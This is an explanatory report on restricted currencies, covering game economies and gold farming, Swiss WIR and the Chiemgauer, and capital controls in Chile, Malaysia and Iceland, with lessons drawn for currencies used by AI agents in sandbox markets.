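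A company can also misjudge how much of a resource it is adding to its game. Scientific American's *What Can Virtual-World Economists Tell Us about Real-World Economies?* describes a new asteroid belt in EVE that contained far too much of a rare mineral, zydrine. Zydrine's price fell for six months, to half its usual level, before the developers reduced the supply from other sources.

Even a company that records every transaction can have trouble measuring how much money exists in its game. EVE Online's *Monthly Economic Report* (2025) for October warned that two of its charts disagreed because they used separate data. A player commenting on the January 2026 report noticed that the total money supply was 2,379 trillion ISK at the end of December and 2,595 trillion at the start of January. That 9% overnight jump is more likely to be a data error than a real increase in the money supply.

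### A gift inside and a payment outside

Gold farming means producing game money, items or characters to sell for ordinary money. Castronova describes a typical sale in EverQuest. The buyer and seller agreed on a price on an auction website, and the buyer sent the dollars. They then met inside the game, often somewhere quiet, and the seller's character handed over the item for nothing, so the game recorded the transfer as a gift. Sony, the owner of EverQuest, said the items were its property and treated selling them as theft, but it could not see the payment.

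A business soon grew up around these gifts. Lehdonvirta and Ernkvist (2011), in *Knowledge Map of the Virtual Economy*, a World Bank report, follow a typical $100 order for gold in World of Warcraft, the most popular online game of the time:

1. The player pays a Chinese retailer through PayPal, which keeps about $2.
2. The retailer checks for fraud, finds that it has no gold on the player's server, and offers $68 for it on a website for suppliers.
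3. A small gaming studio accepts. One of its workers has already earned the gold by playing, for about $23 in wages.
4. The studio passes the gold to the retailer inside the game, and the retailer sends it to the player by in-game mail.

The retailer kept about $30, but a single click on a search advert for "wow gold" could cost $6 to $8, so retailers often lost money on a customer's first order. Some found cheaper ways to advertise, such as arranging dead characters on the ground to spell out a web address.

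Other sales don't need a gift. Heeks (2008), in *Current Analysis and Future Research Agenda on "Gold Farming"*, describes power-levelling, in which customers hand over their passwords and a worker plays their characters to raise their levels. Taking a World of Warcraft character from level 40 to level 60 cost about $50 in 2008. Firms also sold whole accounts, such as one with a level-75 character in Final Fantasy XI for about $400. The buyer gets everything in the account, and the game company might notice only a new password.

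Game companies can ban the accounts they catch producing currency for sale, but the producers treat bans as a business cost and open new accounts. An industry expert told Lehdonvirta and Ernkvist that workers playing by hand produced 30% of the game currency that retailers sold, while automated characters, or bots, produced 50% and hackers stole the other 20% from players. This trade also harmed players who never bought currency, because hackers stole from some of them and bots occupied the best places to hunt.

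### How large was the trade?

Castronova made the first serious attempt to measure a game economy in dollars. EverQuest's currency, the platinum piece, sold for an average of 1.07 cents in 616 auctions. The average character gained money and equipment worth about 319 platinum pieces, or $3.42, per hour of play.

He also estimated the output of Norrath, the world of EverQuest. From auctions of characters, he valued each level a character gained at about $13. He then used a survey of players to estimate that together they created roughly $15,000 of value an hour, or $135 million a year. That was $2,266 per person, about the same as in Russia at the time.

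The comparison with Russia is less reliable than it sounds. The calculation divides output among the roughly 60,000 people who were playing at any one moment. Divided among all 400,000 subscribers, output was under $340 each. The survey's 3,619 respondents came from fan websites, so Castronova had to adjust for the number of serious players among them. The method also values everything at the price of the few things people sold. Sales on one auction site came to about 3.5% of output, and prices would have collapsed if many more players had tried to cash out.

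Later estimates of gold farming worldwide vary widely. Heeks's best guess in 2008 was $500 million a year, probably not below $200 million and possibly more than $1 billion, with about 400,000 people working in the business. His sources led to different totals. One set of data suggested that players spent an average of $10 a year each, or $200 million for 20 million subscribers. On two EverQuest II servers where Sony had opened an official market, the average was $46, which would make $920 million, though people probably spend more when a trade is safe and legal. A third estimate, based on the workforce, was $1.4 billion, assuming that 400,000 workers earned $145 a month and that other costs equalled their wages.

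Lehdonvirta and Ernkvist estimate that players spent $3.0 billion with gold sellers in 2009. For each region, they multiplied the number of paying players by the share who bought from gold sellers, about one in four, and by those buyers' average annual spending. For China this gives 69 million × 25% × $87.50, or about $1.5 billion.

One line of the table is inconsistent. For Europe, North America and Japan, it lists 30 million players, 22% of them buyers, spending $369 each. That makes $2.4 billion, but the table gives $578 million, the result of using the $87.50 estimated for poorer countries. With the $369 figure, the world total would be about $4.9 billion. But that figure comes from a Korean survey and may be too high for Western players. An earlier survey that Heeks cites suggests Western buyers spent about $45 a year.

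The rise from Heeks's estimate of $500 million to $3.0 billion a year later therefore reflects differences in method more than growth. Even the low estimates put the industry's sales at hundreds of millions of dollars, almost all of it in currencies that were supposed to be closed.

### Four ways to respond

| Response | Official way in for money | Official way out | Main cost to players |
|---|---|---|---|
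| RuneScape's trade limits | None | None | Large gifts, loans and winnings |
| EVE's PLEX, the WoW Token | Yes | Only as game time or company products | Richer players can buy an advantage |
| Diablo III's auction house | Yes | Yes, for a fee | Less reason to hunt for items |
| Second Life's Linden dollar | Yes | Yes | Savings depend on an exchange rate |

#### RuneScape bans unequal trades

When a player sells game currency for real money, the transfer inside the game is a gift, so a game company can try to curb these sales by restricting gifts. Jagex, the British company behind RuneScape, did this in December 2007. Its software compared the market value of what each side offered in a trade, and blocked the trade if the difference was more than a few thousand coins within a short period.

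This made selling gold very slow. Heeks found 5 million RuneScape coins on sale for about $20 in mid-2008. If the limit were 3,000 coins every 15 minutes, delivering them would take 1,667 trades and more than 17 days of continuous play. The coins were still on sale half a year after the limits came in, so sellers must either have found ways round the limits or have been advertising gold that they could not easily deliver. The limits also did not stop people selling services. A firm would complete a RuneScape quest called Lost City for $15, needing only the customer's password.

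The limits also hurt ordinary players, who could no longer give a friend a valuable sword, help a new player with a large sum, or lend money freely. Jagex also had to remove most fights in which the winner took the loser's belongings, since a gold seller could deliver gold by losing to the buyer on purpose. Many players had considered these fights the best part of the game.

Jagex held a vote on the limits, and most voters wanted them removed. It restored free trade in February 2011. Bots and gold sellers came back in large numbers, and in 2013 Jagex introduced an official way to buy gold.

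RuneScape is the best evidence that a company can make a currency much harder to sell for real money. But the company had to restrict nearly every generous or risky interaction between players, because its software could not distinguish a gift from the delivery of currency that a player had bought.

#### Gates that let money in

The official method that Jagex eventually chose had already worked in EVE, where players can buy an item called PLEX from the company with ordinary money and sell it to other players for ISK. Whoever holds the item can use it to pay for playing time. World of Warcraft has had a similar item, the WoW Token, since 2015.

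Here is an example with invented prices. Maya, who has money but little time, buys a token from the company for $20 and sells it in the game to Tom for 200,000 gold. Tom has plenty of time and earned the gold by playing. He exchanges the token for a month's subscription, which would have cost him $15. The sale moves existing gold from Tom to Maya and creates no new gold, so unlike a faucet, the token does not directly add to inflation.

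The official token competes with gold farmers. If the token gives buyers 10,000 gold per dollar, an illegal seller has to offer more, perhaps 15,000, to make up for the buyer's risk of being cheated or banned. The farmer then earns a third less than the token price for the same gold, and some farmers will give up.

It doesn't remove the trade, because it serves only half of the market. Tom can use his gold to save $15 a month on his subscription, which is almost as good as cash. But if he earns ten times the gold he needs for that, the company won't give him dollars for the rest. Blizzard, which makes World of Warcraft, also lets players turn tokens into credit for its other products, but that isn't cash either. Anyone who farms gold for a living still has to sell it outside.

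#### Gates that let money out

Sony's market for EverQuest II was an early attempt to serve sellers as well, and about 22% of players on the two servers that had it signed up to trade. Blizzard tried the idea on a much larger scale in Diablo III, where players kill monsters and collect the equipment they drop. From 2012, players could auction this equipment for real money and withdraw their earnings, minus fees.

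Blizzard closed the real-money auction house in March 2014 because it had undermined the reason to play. Spending 20 hours hunting for a sword seems pointless if a player can buy a slightly better one for $5. Blizzard closed the auction house for game gold on the same day, which suggests that convertibility was only part of the problem, since easy trade of any kind let players skip the hunt. Blizzard then made most of the best equipment impossible to trade, which stops sales of single items but not of whole accounts.

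Software faults also do more damage when players can sell game currency for real money. In May 2013, a fault in Diablo III's auction house let some players duplicate huge amounts of gold. In a closed game, this would have caused inflation. Diablo III players could also sell the gold for dollars, and Blizzard had to shut the auction houses while it tracked the gold down.

Convertibility could do less harm to Second Life because it is a virtual world with no monsters and no contest to win. Its users build and sell things such as clothes and houses, and they can exchange its currency, the Linden dollar, for US dollars and back. Because this exchange is legal, users have little reason to trade currency in secret.

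The operator takes on much of the work of a central bank. Scientific American reported that the company's chief financial officer managed the supply of Linden dollars to keep the exchange rate steady. Suppose users want to sell 50 million Linden dollars at 250 to the US dollar, and others want to buy only 40 million. The company can let the rate fall, which makes everyone's savings worth less, or spend $40,000 of its own money to buy the other 10 million. It can also shrink the supply over time by handing out less money or charging higher fees. A recession in the outside economy that made users sell more Linden dollars would force the same choice. Entropia Universe, another virtual world, went further and fixed its rate at 10 to the US dollar, so the company can't let the rate fall without breaking its promise.

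### When a rule change costs players $1.75 billion

The companies behind these games worried mostly that outside money would spoil the game, but in October 2025 a rule in one game reduced people's real-world wealth.

Players of Counter-Strike 2, a shooting game, collect "skins", decorative designs for weapons. Valve, the game's owner, runs an official market for them that works much like the gates above. Money can enter, but sellers' earnings stay in a Steam Wallet, which they can use to buy games and more skins but can't cash out. Valve's fees take about 15% of each sale, according to Guli (2026) in *CS2 trading sites in 2026*. Outside sites pay cash, and Shi, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *CSTrader*, use 2% as a typical selling fee there. For a $1,000 knife, a seller would get about $850 in store credit from Valve or $980 in cash from one of these sites. This difference is a likely reason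 that most trading takes place through unofficial channels, a pattern D'Anastasio (2025) reported in *Market for 'Counter-Strike' Items Falls $1.75 Billion Overnight*.

Knives and gloves were the most valuable items because players could get new ones only by luck. On 22 October 2025, Valve let players exchange five items from the next tier down, called Covert, for a knife or a pair of gloves. In an invented market with 100 knives worth $1,000 each and 400 Covert items worth $50 each, the items are worth $120,000 in total. After the change, anyone can buy five Covert items for $250 and exchange them for a $1,000 knife. As people do this, Covert prices rise and knife prices fall until the profit disappears, say at $100 and $500. Ignoring the few items already exchanged, the market is now worth $90,000, a quarter less. Knife owners have lost $50,000 and Covert owners have gained $20,000.

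The real market also fell by 25% overnight, or about $1.75 billion, according to D'Anastasio. A 20-year-old London trader with $1 million worth of items said he lost $270,000 in less than a day. *CS2 Skin Market Crash* cites a knife that dropped from $1,300 to $480, while Covert items became more expensive.

Nobody knows the exact loss. Tom's Hardware's *Ludicrous $6 billion Counter Strike 2 skins market crashes* put it at $3 billion of the market's $6 billion. Such totals, like Castronova's estimates, are calculated by multiplying recent prices by the number of items, so they overstate what owners could have got by all selling at once. Prices partly recovered within weeks but later fell again, and by November 2026 the market was worth roughly half its October 2025 peak, a drop of about $4 billion (Wise, 2026, *CS2 item market cap falls by almost half in a year*). Over a whole year, other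 things may also have contributed to the fall.

The losses happened because Valve changed its own game, and they didn't depend on anyone breaking a rule. The change affected people's savings because outside sites had made the items convertible. Valve's one-way gate gave little protection, since a currency or an item is convertible as soon as somebody outside will reliably pay for it.

Rule changes like this are hard to prepare for. Shi and colleagues tested AI agents on real Counter-Strike prices from 25 September to 15 November 2025, with $10,000 of simulated money. Their market index fell by 15.6%, while their system's results ranged from a gain of 7.6% to a loss of 6.5%, depending on the language model. Adding an agent that read Valve's official announcements did not help, and in one comparison it cut the return from 5.9% to 3.8%. The test covered a single volatile period, so small differences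 could be luck, but it makes sense that news is of little use if prices fall as soon as it appears.

### What carries over to agents

The operator of a sandbox for AI agents could record and reverse every transfer inside it, as game companies can, but the agents' owners could still pay each other outside the sandbox. In the earlier example of equal budgets, Ana's assistant outbid Ben's for a slot on a computing cluster. Ben could have sent Ana $50 from his bank account to have her assistant drop out. No credits would have moved, so even a perfect record of credits would show only that one assistant stopped bidding.

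If Ben wanted Ana's credits, her assistant could overpay his for something worthless. RuneScape's software could detect this kind of trade because steel swords are identical and have a market price. Agents will often sell made-to-order work, such as a summary of a long report, which has no obvious price, so an operator that blocked every odd-looking deal would block many honest ones. Small limits on each trade would also hinder agents less than human players, because an agent could easily make 1,667 trades in a row. A monthly limit on each owner's total transfers would be harder to evade, but it would also restrict owners whose agents do a lot of honest business.

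Account sales also have an equivalent among AI agents, since owners can already sell an agent's ERC-8004 identity. A sandbox could forbid this, but a company that owned an agent could still be sold, and the agent's identity and credits would go with it.

Other lessons from games apply less well to agent economies. Games could treat bots as cheats, and half the gold on sale came from bots. In an agent economy, every participant is a program, so operators would lose one of the clearest signs of farming. However, they wouldn't have to worry about making the activity less fun. Diablo III's auction house failed because hunting for equipment was the point of the game, but people don't mind if an assistant finds a quicker way to book a hotel.

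The incentive to get around the rules may also be stronger in an agent economy. People paid billions of dollars a year for game gold that could buy only virtual items. Credits that bought computing power or priority in a queue would be worth money to businesses, which would have the resources to put far more effort into evading the rules.

Better identity checks could give agent sandboxes an advantage over games. Lehdonvirta and Ernkvist point out that gold sellers risked nothing worse than losing their accounts, and new accounts were cheap. If every agent had a verified legal owner, as Tomašev and colleagues propose, an operator could ban the owner as well as the account. That would raise the penalty for anyone caught, but the operator would still have to connect a payment it can't see with a trade that looks like a bad bargain.

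## Do restricted currencies outside games stay restricted?

Game companies restrict their currencies mostly to protect the game. People who create local or business currencies usually want to keep spending within a group of members. They make the money hard to exchange for ordinary money, so whoever receives it has to spend it with another member. The largest of these currencies, the Swiss WIR, dates from 1934, and its issuer still refuses to redeem it for ordinary francs. Members have found other ways to exchange it for francs, but usually at a loss.

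### Business credit that nobody redeems

WIR is short for *Wirtschaftsring*, or "economic circle". It began in Zurich during the Depression, when producers had growing stocks of unsold goods and many people were putting off spending their money (Vuillaume, *WIR*, 2015). Sixteen founders set up a cooperative, now called Bank WIR, to create extra money for small firms.

Suppose a hotel needs painting but is short of cash. The cooperative lends it 10,000 WIR against collateral, with one WIR priced as one Swiss franc. The hotel pays the painter in WIR, the painter spends them on a used van from a garage, and the garage spends them on a staff party at the hotel. Nobody in this chain needed francs, and the 10,000 WIR cease to exist when the hotel uses them to repay the loan.

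The network grew from 814 participants in 1948 to almost 83,000 in 1997, according to Stodder's *Complementary Credit Networks and Macro-Economic Stability* (2009). Annual turnover peaked at 2.5 billion WIR in 1993. But members' balances in 2003 were only about a sixth of 1% of Switzerland's broad money supply.

Members who earned more WIR than they could use sold the surplus for francs at a discount. The cooperative banned this trade in 1973 and began looking for offenders, though some direct sales continued. Members can also buy goods with WIR and resell the goods for francs. Vuillaume considers this compatible with the rules, and it would be hard to ban because WIR is meant for buying goods.

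Turning WIR into francs by buying and reselling goods can be expensive. Stodder found that 20 used cars on the WIR website cost 47% more on average than the same models in Britain. At that difference, a member who buys a car for 14,700 WIR and resells it for 10,000 francs gets 68 centimes per WIR. This estimate is rough because the sample was small, the differences varied widely and the comparison was with another country. But it suggests that the inconvenience of WIR can work like an exit fee of about a third.

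Under the *Allgemeine Geschäftsbedingungen der WIR Bank Genossenschaft* (2026), members who close their accounts can only spend their remaining WIR, through a limited range of products and platforms, and must do so within ten years. Members who leave with a debt immediately owe the same number of francs. A departing member who owed 10,000 WIR could save 3,200 francs by secretly buying credits at 68 centimes each, so the debt rule gives departing members a reason to make a trade that the bank prohibits.

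The ban has lasted, but the currency seems to have shrunk. Vuillaume gives turnover of 1.43 billion WIR in 2014, when the bank earned 23.1 million in commission from the network. Bank WIR's *Finanzbericht Geschäftsjahr 2025* puts that commission at 6.1 million in 2025. If the bank charged the same rates in both years, turnover fell by nearly three quarters, but the rates may have changed. Pressure to use the currency can also drive firms away. When the bank required account holders to accept WIR for at least 3% of their sales, many firms closed their accounts, according to a newspaper report summarised on niepelt.ch.

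### Closed to money, open to recessions

Stodder's main finding is that WIR turnover tends to rise when the rest of the economy slows. Firms run short of francs in a recession, so they pay one another in WIR instead. From 1948 to 2003, one percentage point more GDP growth went with 0.7 to 0.8 points less growth in WIR turnover the next year, other things equal. Over longer periods, WIR and the economy grew together.

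This may help members survive a recession, but it also means that banning exchange did not insulate WIR from the wider economy. An agent currency could behave similarly. If companies ran short of dollars, they might have their agents pay in credits wherever possible, and sandbox activity would surge during a crisis in the human economy.

Stodder suspects that the 1973 ban on selling WIR weakened its stabilising effect by making the currency less useful. The evidence is mixed. Turnover responded to unemployment roughly two to four times as strongly before 1973 as afterwards, but the response to GDP was stronger before 1973 in two versions of the statistical model and weaker in a third. Fixed exchange rates also collapsed around that time, and the cooperative began excluding large firms, so the ban may not have caused the change.

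The source of the extra spending is also unclear. Stodder's 2009 paper found that WIR changed hands faster in bad times, while the amount in members' accounts tended to fall. But *The Macro-Stability of Swiss WIR-Bank Spending* (Stodder, 2011) used data on separate industries and attributed the extra spending to new balances rather than faster circulation. The difference matters when designing such a currency, because an issuer can cap new credit much more easily than it can control how often people spend what they have.

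Criscione et al. (2022) present the stabilising effect as an empirical result for complementary currencies in general. However, Stodder wrote or co-wrote three of the four studies they cite for it, so the effect needs more independent testing.

Argentina's barter clubs, whose members traded in local currencies called *créditos*, offer some support from a much deeper crisis. Stodder summarises surveys by Colacelli and Blackburn from the recession of 2002 and 2003, which found that créditos circulated more where pesos were scarce. Users' income gains averaged 15% of the country's mean personal income, and use was especially common among women and less skilled employees. But people who adopt a currency mainly because ordinary money is scarce may abandon it when ordinary money returns.

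### Paying to leave

Businesses can exchange the Chiemgauer, a regional currency that began in Bavaria in 2002, for euros, but they pay a fee. *Chiemgauer Complementary Currency* (Gelleri and Stodder, 2021) sets out the rules, which Gelleri, the currency's founder, helped to create. Consumers buy Chiemgauer for one euro each and can't change them back. Businesses get €94.05 for 100 Chiemgauer. Of the rest, €3 goes to a local non-profit that the customer has chosen, €2 covers running costs and €0.95 is tax.

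Holding the currency also costs money. Electronic balances lose 6% a year after the first 90 days, and a paper note needs a new sticker every six months, costing 3% of its value. WIR's notes from 1938 also needed a paid stamp every month and were valid for a year, but the cooperative abandoned the idea in 1948.

The exit fee and the holding charge together encourage shops to spend their Chiemgauer. A shop with 100 electronic Chiemgauer can exchange them today and lose 5.95 to the exit fee, or keep them until it has something to buy. The holding charge takes about 15 months to reach 5.95, so keeping them is better if the shop expects to spend them before then. Without the exit fee, the shop could avoid the holding charge by taking the euros at once. The holding charge in turn discourages it from leaving the money idle for years.

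Gelleri and Stodder cite surveys in which 54% of businesses never exchanged Chiemgauer for euros, and businesses spent about two thirds of their Chiemgauer income again. At that rate, 100 Chiemgauer produce total sales of 300 (100 + 67 + 44 and so on) before they all leave circulation. If businesses spent only half of their Chiemgauer income again, the total would be 200.

In 2019 each Chiemgauer changed hands about four times, more than three times as often as a euro. The holding charge may be one reason, but members also join to support local shops and charities, so they might have spent the money quickly without it. Vuillaume reports an older criticism that such charges encourage people to spend mainly just before the next payment is due.

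Consumers aren't supposed to be able to exchange Chiemgauer for euros, but they can sometimes get euros as change. Many businesses give change in euros, though they don't have to, so a customer who pays for a €6 item with a 10-Chiemgauer note may get €4 back.

The Chiemgauer tests these rules only on a small scale. It is Germany's largest regional currency by turnover, but only about 560 businesses accepted it in 2016, according to Cremer, Faininger and colleagues (2020). Non-profits had received about €740,000 by 2020, which at 3% of purchases implies that people had bought roughly €25 million of the currency in 17 years. Purchases fell in 2017 and then stagnated until 2020, when they rose by 6% even though consumers were spending less overall.

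### Which restriction suits agents?

| Restriction | Example | Cost to the holder | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exit fee | Chiemgauer | About 6% | Too small to stop a panic |
| Ban on exchange | WIR | A discount, perhaps a third | Members can resell goods |
| Holding charge or expiry | Chiemgauer, early WIR notes | 6% a year for Chiemgauer | Encourages leaving as well as spending |
| No transfers between users | Points for a shared resource | Whatever they don't spend | Users can pay each other in other ways |

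A fixed fee works in ordinary times, when a holder compares a 6% loss with the trouble of finding something to buy. If businesses feared that the Chiemgauer was about to lose 40% of its value, they would all pay the 6%, and the issuer would need enough euros to redeem everyone's holdings. Bank WIR doesn't promise francs for WIR, so a panic there would instead increase the discount at which WIR trades.

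Agents could weaken several of these restrictions by acting quickly. A charge of 6% a year costs an agent less than a thousandth of 1% if it holds the credits for an hour, so a charge meant to discourage hoarding would have to be much steeper. An expiry date could also cause trouble if thousands of agents all waited until the last second to buy.

The discount on WIR depends partly on the effort of turning it into francs. Someone who wants francs has to find a car, inspect it, buy it with WIR and find another buyer. An agent might buy computing time with credits and resell it for dollars within seconds. If many agents did this, competition would shrink the discount, and the currency would become almost convertible even though the rules still forbade exchange. Fast trading would erode an exit fee less, because the fee takes the same share of every withdrawal, but agents would use the official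 exit only while it was cheaper than reselling something.

A stricter option is to let users spend credits but never transfer them to one another. Agents then can't pay each other, so this suits a currency used only to allocate a resource. Tomašev and colleagues suggest linking some agent currencies to shared computing resources. For example, eight university laboratories sharing a computing cluster could each get 1,000 points a week. Their agents would bid for time on the cluster, and the points they spent would return to a common pool. Outsiders would have no reason to buy the points because they couldn't use them.

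The laboratories could still cheat, for example if one paid another to run a job for it. But there are only eight of them, and they know one another and share a research budget, so someone would probably notice. If the cluster served 8,000 companies and an hour on it was worth $1,000, this kind of cheating would be much harder to prevent.

### Would many currencies isolate risk?

The decline of WIR is only weak evidence for the proposal by Tomašev and colleagues to isolate risk with several specialised agent currencies. WIR turnover fell by about a third between 1993 and 2003, but Stodder considers WIR too small to be an important determinant of Swiss GDP. A similar fall in a currency that handled a tenth of the country's trade might have done real damage.

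Trouble can also spread through members who use both currencies, even if they never exchange one for the other. WIR members usually accept WIR for only part of a bill, and they have to pay wages, rent and taxes in francs. Suppose a builder charges 100,000 and receives 60,000 francs and 40,000 WIR. The builder owes 55,000 francs in wages and taxes, and 30,000 to suppliers who normally take WIR. If the suppliers lose confidence in WIR and demand francs, the builder needs 85,000 francs, is 25,000 short, and may be unable to pay the staff.

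Owners of agents would be in the same position if they earned credits but paid their bills in dollars. An owner who had agents in five markets and lost money in one could also spread the losses to the other four by withdrawing money from them to cover its debts.

Separate currencies also need rules for exchange between them. Ten currencies form 45 pairs, and problems can spread between markets through each pair that agents can exchange. Routing all exchanges through one common currency would reduce the links to ten, but a failure of that currency would then affect every market. Banning exchange would remove these links, but an agent with plenty of credits for data and none for computing time could not trade one for the other.

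Small currencies are also less convenient. As the Chiemgauer network grew and businesses learned to use it, their average costs fell from 4% of sales to 2.5%. Splitting one large agent market into ten would probably raise costs and give owners more reason to try to get around the boundary.

Parts of an economy may become partly separated even when they share a currency. Tomašev and colleagues cite Mattsson and colleagues' 2023 study of Sarafu, a digital community currency in Kenya, as evidence that circulation forms local hubs. When people trade mostly with their neighbours, one neighbourhood's problems spread less easily to the next. Agents have no such reason to trade locally, and Tomašev and colleagues caution that larger digital currencies may behave differently.

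Separate currencies probably offer the most protection when one issuer makes a mistake. The WIR cooperative has at times issued too much credit, though Stodder thinks sensible overdraft limits now prevent this. If the issuer of an agent currency did the same, prices in that currency would rise, but agents' balances in other currencies would keep their purchasing power.

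## Can governments control what crosses an economic border?

Bank WIR can close the account of a member who breaks its rules. A government can also fine or imprison people and inspect goods at the border, so it should be able to keep money on one side more easily than Bank WIR can. Governments try to do this with capital controls, which Klein (2012) defines in *Capital Controls* as rules, taxes or fees on financial transactions that treat residents and non-residents differently. These controls seem to affect the kind of money that crosses a border more reliably than the amount.

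### Why governments restrict money

A government can't simultaneously fix its exchange rate, let money move freely across its border and set interest rates to suit its own economy. Economists call this the trilemma. Suppose a country fixes its currency, the crown, at 4 to the dollar and sets its interest rate at 8% to slow inflation, while dollars earn 3%. Investors can borrow dollars, change them into crowns and gain 5% a year as long as the exchange rate holds. To stop the crown from rising, the central bank has to sell them as many crowns as they want, and this new money pushes the interest rate back towards 3%. The bank can keep its interest rate at 8% only by letting the crown rise or by limiting how much money comes in.

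The operator of an agent market would face the same choice. If it promises to exchange credits at 50 cents each, and lets anyone buy or sell any number of them, it can't also control the interest rate on loans of credits.

*Capital Controls* (Magud, Reinhart and Rogoff, 2011) lists four fears that lead governments to restrict inflows of capital. A rising currency can hurt exporters, "hot money" may leave as fast as it came, large inflows can encourage reckless lending, and the central bank may lose control of interest rates. Governments usually restrict outflows because people are already rushing to take their money out.

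| Form | On money coming in | On money going out |
|---|---|---|
| Tax | Brazil, 2009: 2% on foreigners' purchases of shares and bonds | Malaysia, 1999: a graduated exit levy |
| Quota | Mexico, 1992: a cap on banks' foreign-currency debts | Argentina, 2001: limits on bank withdrawals |
| Waiting period | Colombia, 2004: foreigners must keep their money in the country for a year | Malaysia, 1998: foreigners must wait a year to take investments out |
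| Ban | Malaysia, 1994: no sales of short-term securities to foreigners | Argentina, 2001: no transfers abroad by investors |

### Chile makes short stays expensive

In the early 1990s, Chile's high interest rates attracted a surge of foreign money. In June 1991, its central bank began to require anyone who borrowed abroad to deposit 20% of the loan with it at no interest. In 1992, it raised the share to 30% and fixed the deposit period at one year, however long the loan lasted. Economists call this an unremunerated reserve requirement.

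Suppose an investor borrows $100 abroad at 6% a year. The central bank holds $30 of it for a year, leaving $70 to invest in Chile. Interest on the idle $30 is $1.80, whether the $70 stays for a month or for three years. The $70 therefore has to earn an extra $1.80, or 2.57%, over its whole stay, which is a high annual rate for a short stay and a low one for a long stay.

| Length of stay | Extra return needed per year |
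|---|---|
| 1 month | 30.9% |
| 3 months | 10.3% |
| 1 year | 2.6% |
| 3 years | 0.9% |

*Controls on Capital Inflows* (De Gregorio, Edwards and Valdés, 2000) gives a general formula for the cost, ignoring compound interest, of *i* × *u*/(1 − *u*) × *h*/*k*. Here *i* is the foreign interest rate, *u* is the share deposited, *h* is the number of months on deposit and *k* is the number of months the investment lasts. The paper lists a cost of about 7% for a three-month stay, but its exact equation gives 10.7% with a 30% deposit and a 6% interest rate.

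Short-term debt fell from 19% of Chile's foreign debt in 1990 to 5% in 1997. De Gregorio and his co-authors estimate that the requirement reduced short-term inflows but not the total, because long-term inflows rose. They found no consistent effect on the exchange rate and only weak evidence that the requirement let Chile keep its interest rates higher.

Even the shift to longer loans may have been smaller than it appeared, because borrowers might have relabelled short loans as long ones, as the researchers acknowledge. Valdés-Prieto and Soto (1998), in *The Effectiveness of Capital Controls*, found that exempt kinds of short-term credit replaced the taxed kinds, so total short-term lending to the private sector didn't fall.

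De Gregorio and colleagues describe "a war of sorts" between officials and investors over loopholes. For a time, borrowers could choose the currency of their deposit. If yen loans cost 2% a year, a borrower who deposited yen and hedged the exchange rate lost about 60 cents on the $30, compared with $1.80 for a dollar deposit. Borrowers used this option mainly in the second half of 1994, and the central bank closed it in January 1995. Six months later, it extended the deposit requirement to certificates for Chilean shares that foreigners traded abroad.

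The requirement also favoured large firms. Small firms couldn't sell long-term bonds abroad, so they had to borrow for short periods at higher interest rates. When investors began selling the peso in 1998, the central bank cut the deposit to 10% in June and to zero in September, because it needed to attract money and a charge on entry would have made that harder.

### Malaysia closes the exit

Malaysia had the opposite problem during the Asian financial crisis. In the summer of 1998, speculators borrowed its currency, the ringgit, and sold it for dollars, hoping to buy it back for less. *Did the Malaysian Capital Controls Work?* (Kaplan and Rodrik, 2002) reports that banks outside Malaysia, mainly in Singapore, offered 20 to 40% a year for ringgit deposits to fund these bets. Banks in Malaysia paid about 11%, so savers moved their money out.

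On 1 September, the government required all sales of ringgit assets to go through authorised firms in Malaysia, which in effect outlawed the Singapore market. It ordered ringgit held abroad to be brought back and barred foreigners from taking investments out for a year. In terms of the trilemma, it gave up free movement of money so that it could both fix the exchange rate, at 3.80 to the dollar, and cut interest rates. Money could still cross the border freely as payment for trade or as profits from foreign-owned factories and similar long-term investments.

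The barrier held surprisingly well. No black market in dollars appeared, and International Monetary Fund (IMF) staff found few attempts at evasion and no sign that firms were misstating import prices. Exempting trade makes it possible to move money abroad by misstating prices. An importer who wants to move $20,000 abroad can ask a friendly supplier to charge $120,000 for machines worth $100,000. The bank approves the payment as ordinary trade, and the supplier puts the extra $20,000 in the importer's foreign account. To catch this, a customs officer would have to know what the machines were worth.

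It is much less clear whether the controls helped the economy. Kaplan and Rodrik compare Malaysia in the year after it imposed controls with South Korea in the year after it asked the IMF for help, about nine months earlier. Relative to its earlier trend, growth in industrial output fell by 15.1 percentage points in Korea and 9.9 points in Malaysia, so Malaysia did 5.2 points better by this measure. But if the comparison covers the same months in both countries, starting in September 1998, Malaysia did 16.7 points worse, because Korea was already recovering.

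The first comparison makes sense only if Malaysia's crisis was still getting worse in August 1998, as Korea's had been when it went to the IMF. Dornbusch (2002), in *Malaysia's Crisis*, argues that it wasn't. In his data, offshore ringgit interest rates fell to about 10% in August and jumped to 28% on the day the controls began, whereas Kaplan and Rodrik put them at 20 to 40% just before the controls. Dornbusch also points out that Malaysia started in better shape, with short-term foreign debt equal to 41% of its currency reserves, compared with 193% for Korea. Soon after the controls began, cuts in American interest rates eased the pressure on the whole region.

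Kaplan and Rodrik adjust for American interest rates and other outside conditions, but they can't separate the effects of the controls from those of the fixed exchange rate and interest rate cuts that came with them. Their result supports the package as a whole, and only if one accepts their timing. The evidence that the controls kept money in is much stronger than the evidence that the controls made Malaysians better off.

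The controls also served political ends. The prime minister dismissed his main rival, the deputy prime minister, the day after the controls began. Kaplan and Rodrik quote the economist Jomo, who argues that the controls gave the government room to rescue its business allies at public expense. The operator of an agent market could similarly abuse the power to freeze withdrawals, for example by letting favoured owners withdraw first.

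### Iceland's temporary controls

Iceland restricted outflows of money after its banks collapsed in 2008 and did not remove the last controls until 2021. The Central Bank of Iceland's *Capital controls* says that households and businesses regained the freedom to move money abroad in late 2016 and early 2017, while investors with krónur held offshore had to wait until 2019.

In March 2017, the central bank agreed to buy about 90 billion krónur from some of those investors at 137.5 to the euro, Fortune (2017) reported. That comes to about €655 million. The Irish Times' *Iceland exits capital controls eight years after banking crash* valued the same krónur at €783 million, which implies a market rate of about 115. At that rate, the investors gave up about 16% of their money's value to leave early.

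According to the same article, pension funds had made full use of their exemptions from the controls, but the public had not rushed to invest abroad when other restrictions eased. Iceland's problem had become too much money coming in. Central Banking's *Iceland lifts capital controls* reports that the country kept its limits on inflows to deter investors from borrowing at low rates elsewhere and investing in Iceland, where rates were higher.

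### How to measure a border from outside

Economists use price gaps like the 16% discount to judge how closed a border is. If the same asset is cheaper on one side, traders can profit by buying it there and selling it on the other, and their trades push the two prices together. The gap can last only if crossing is costly or forbidden, so it roughly measures the cost of the cheapest way across, legal or illegal.

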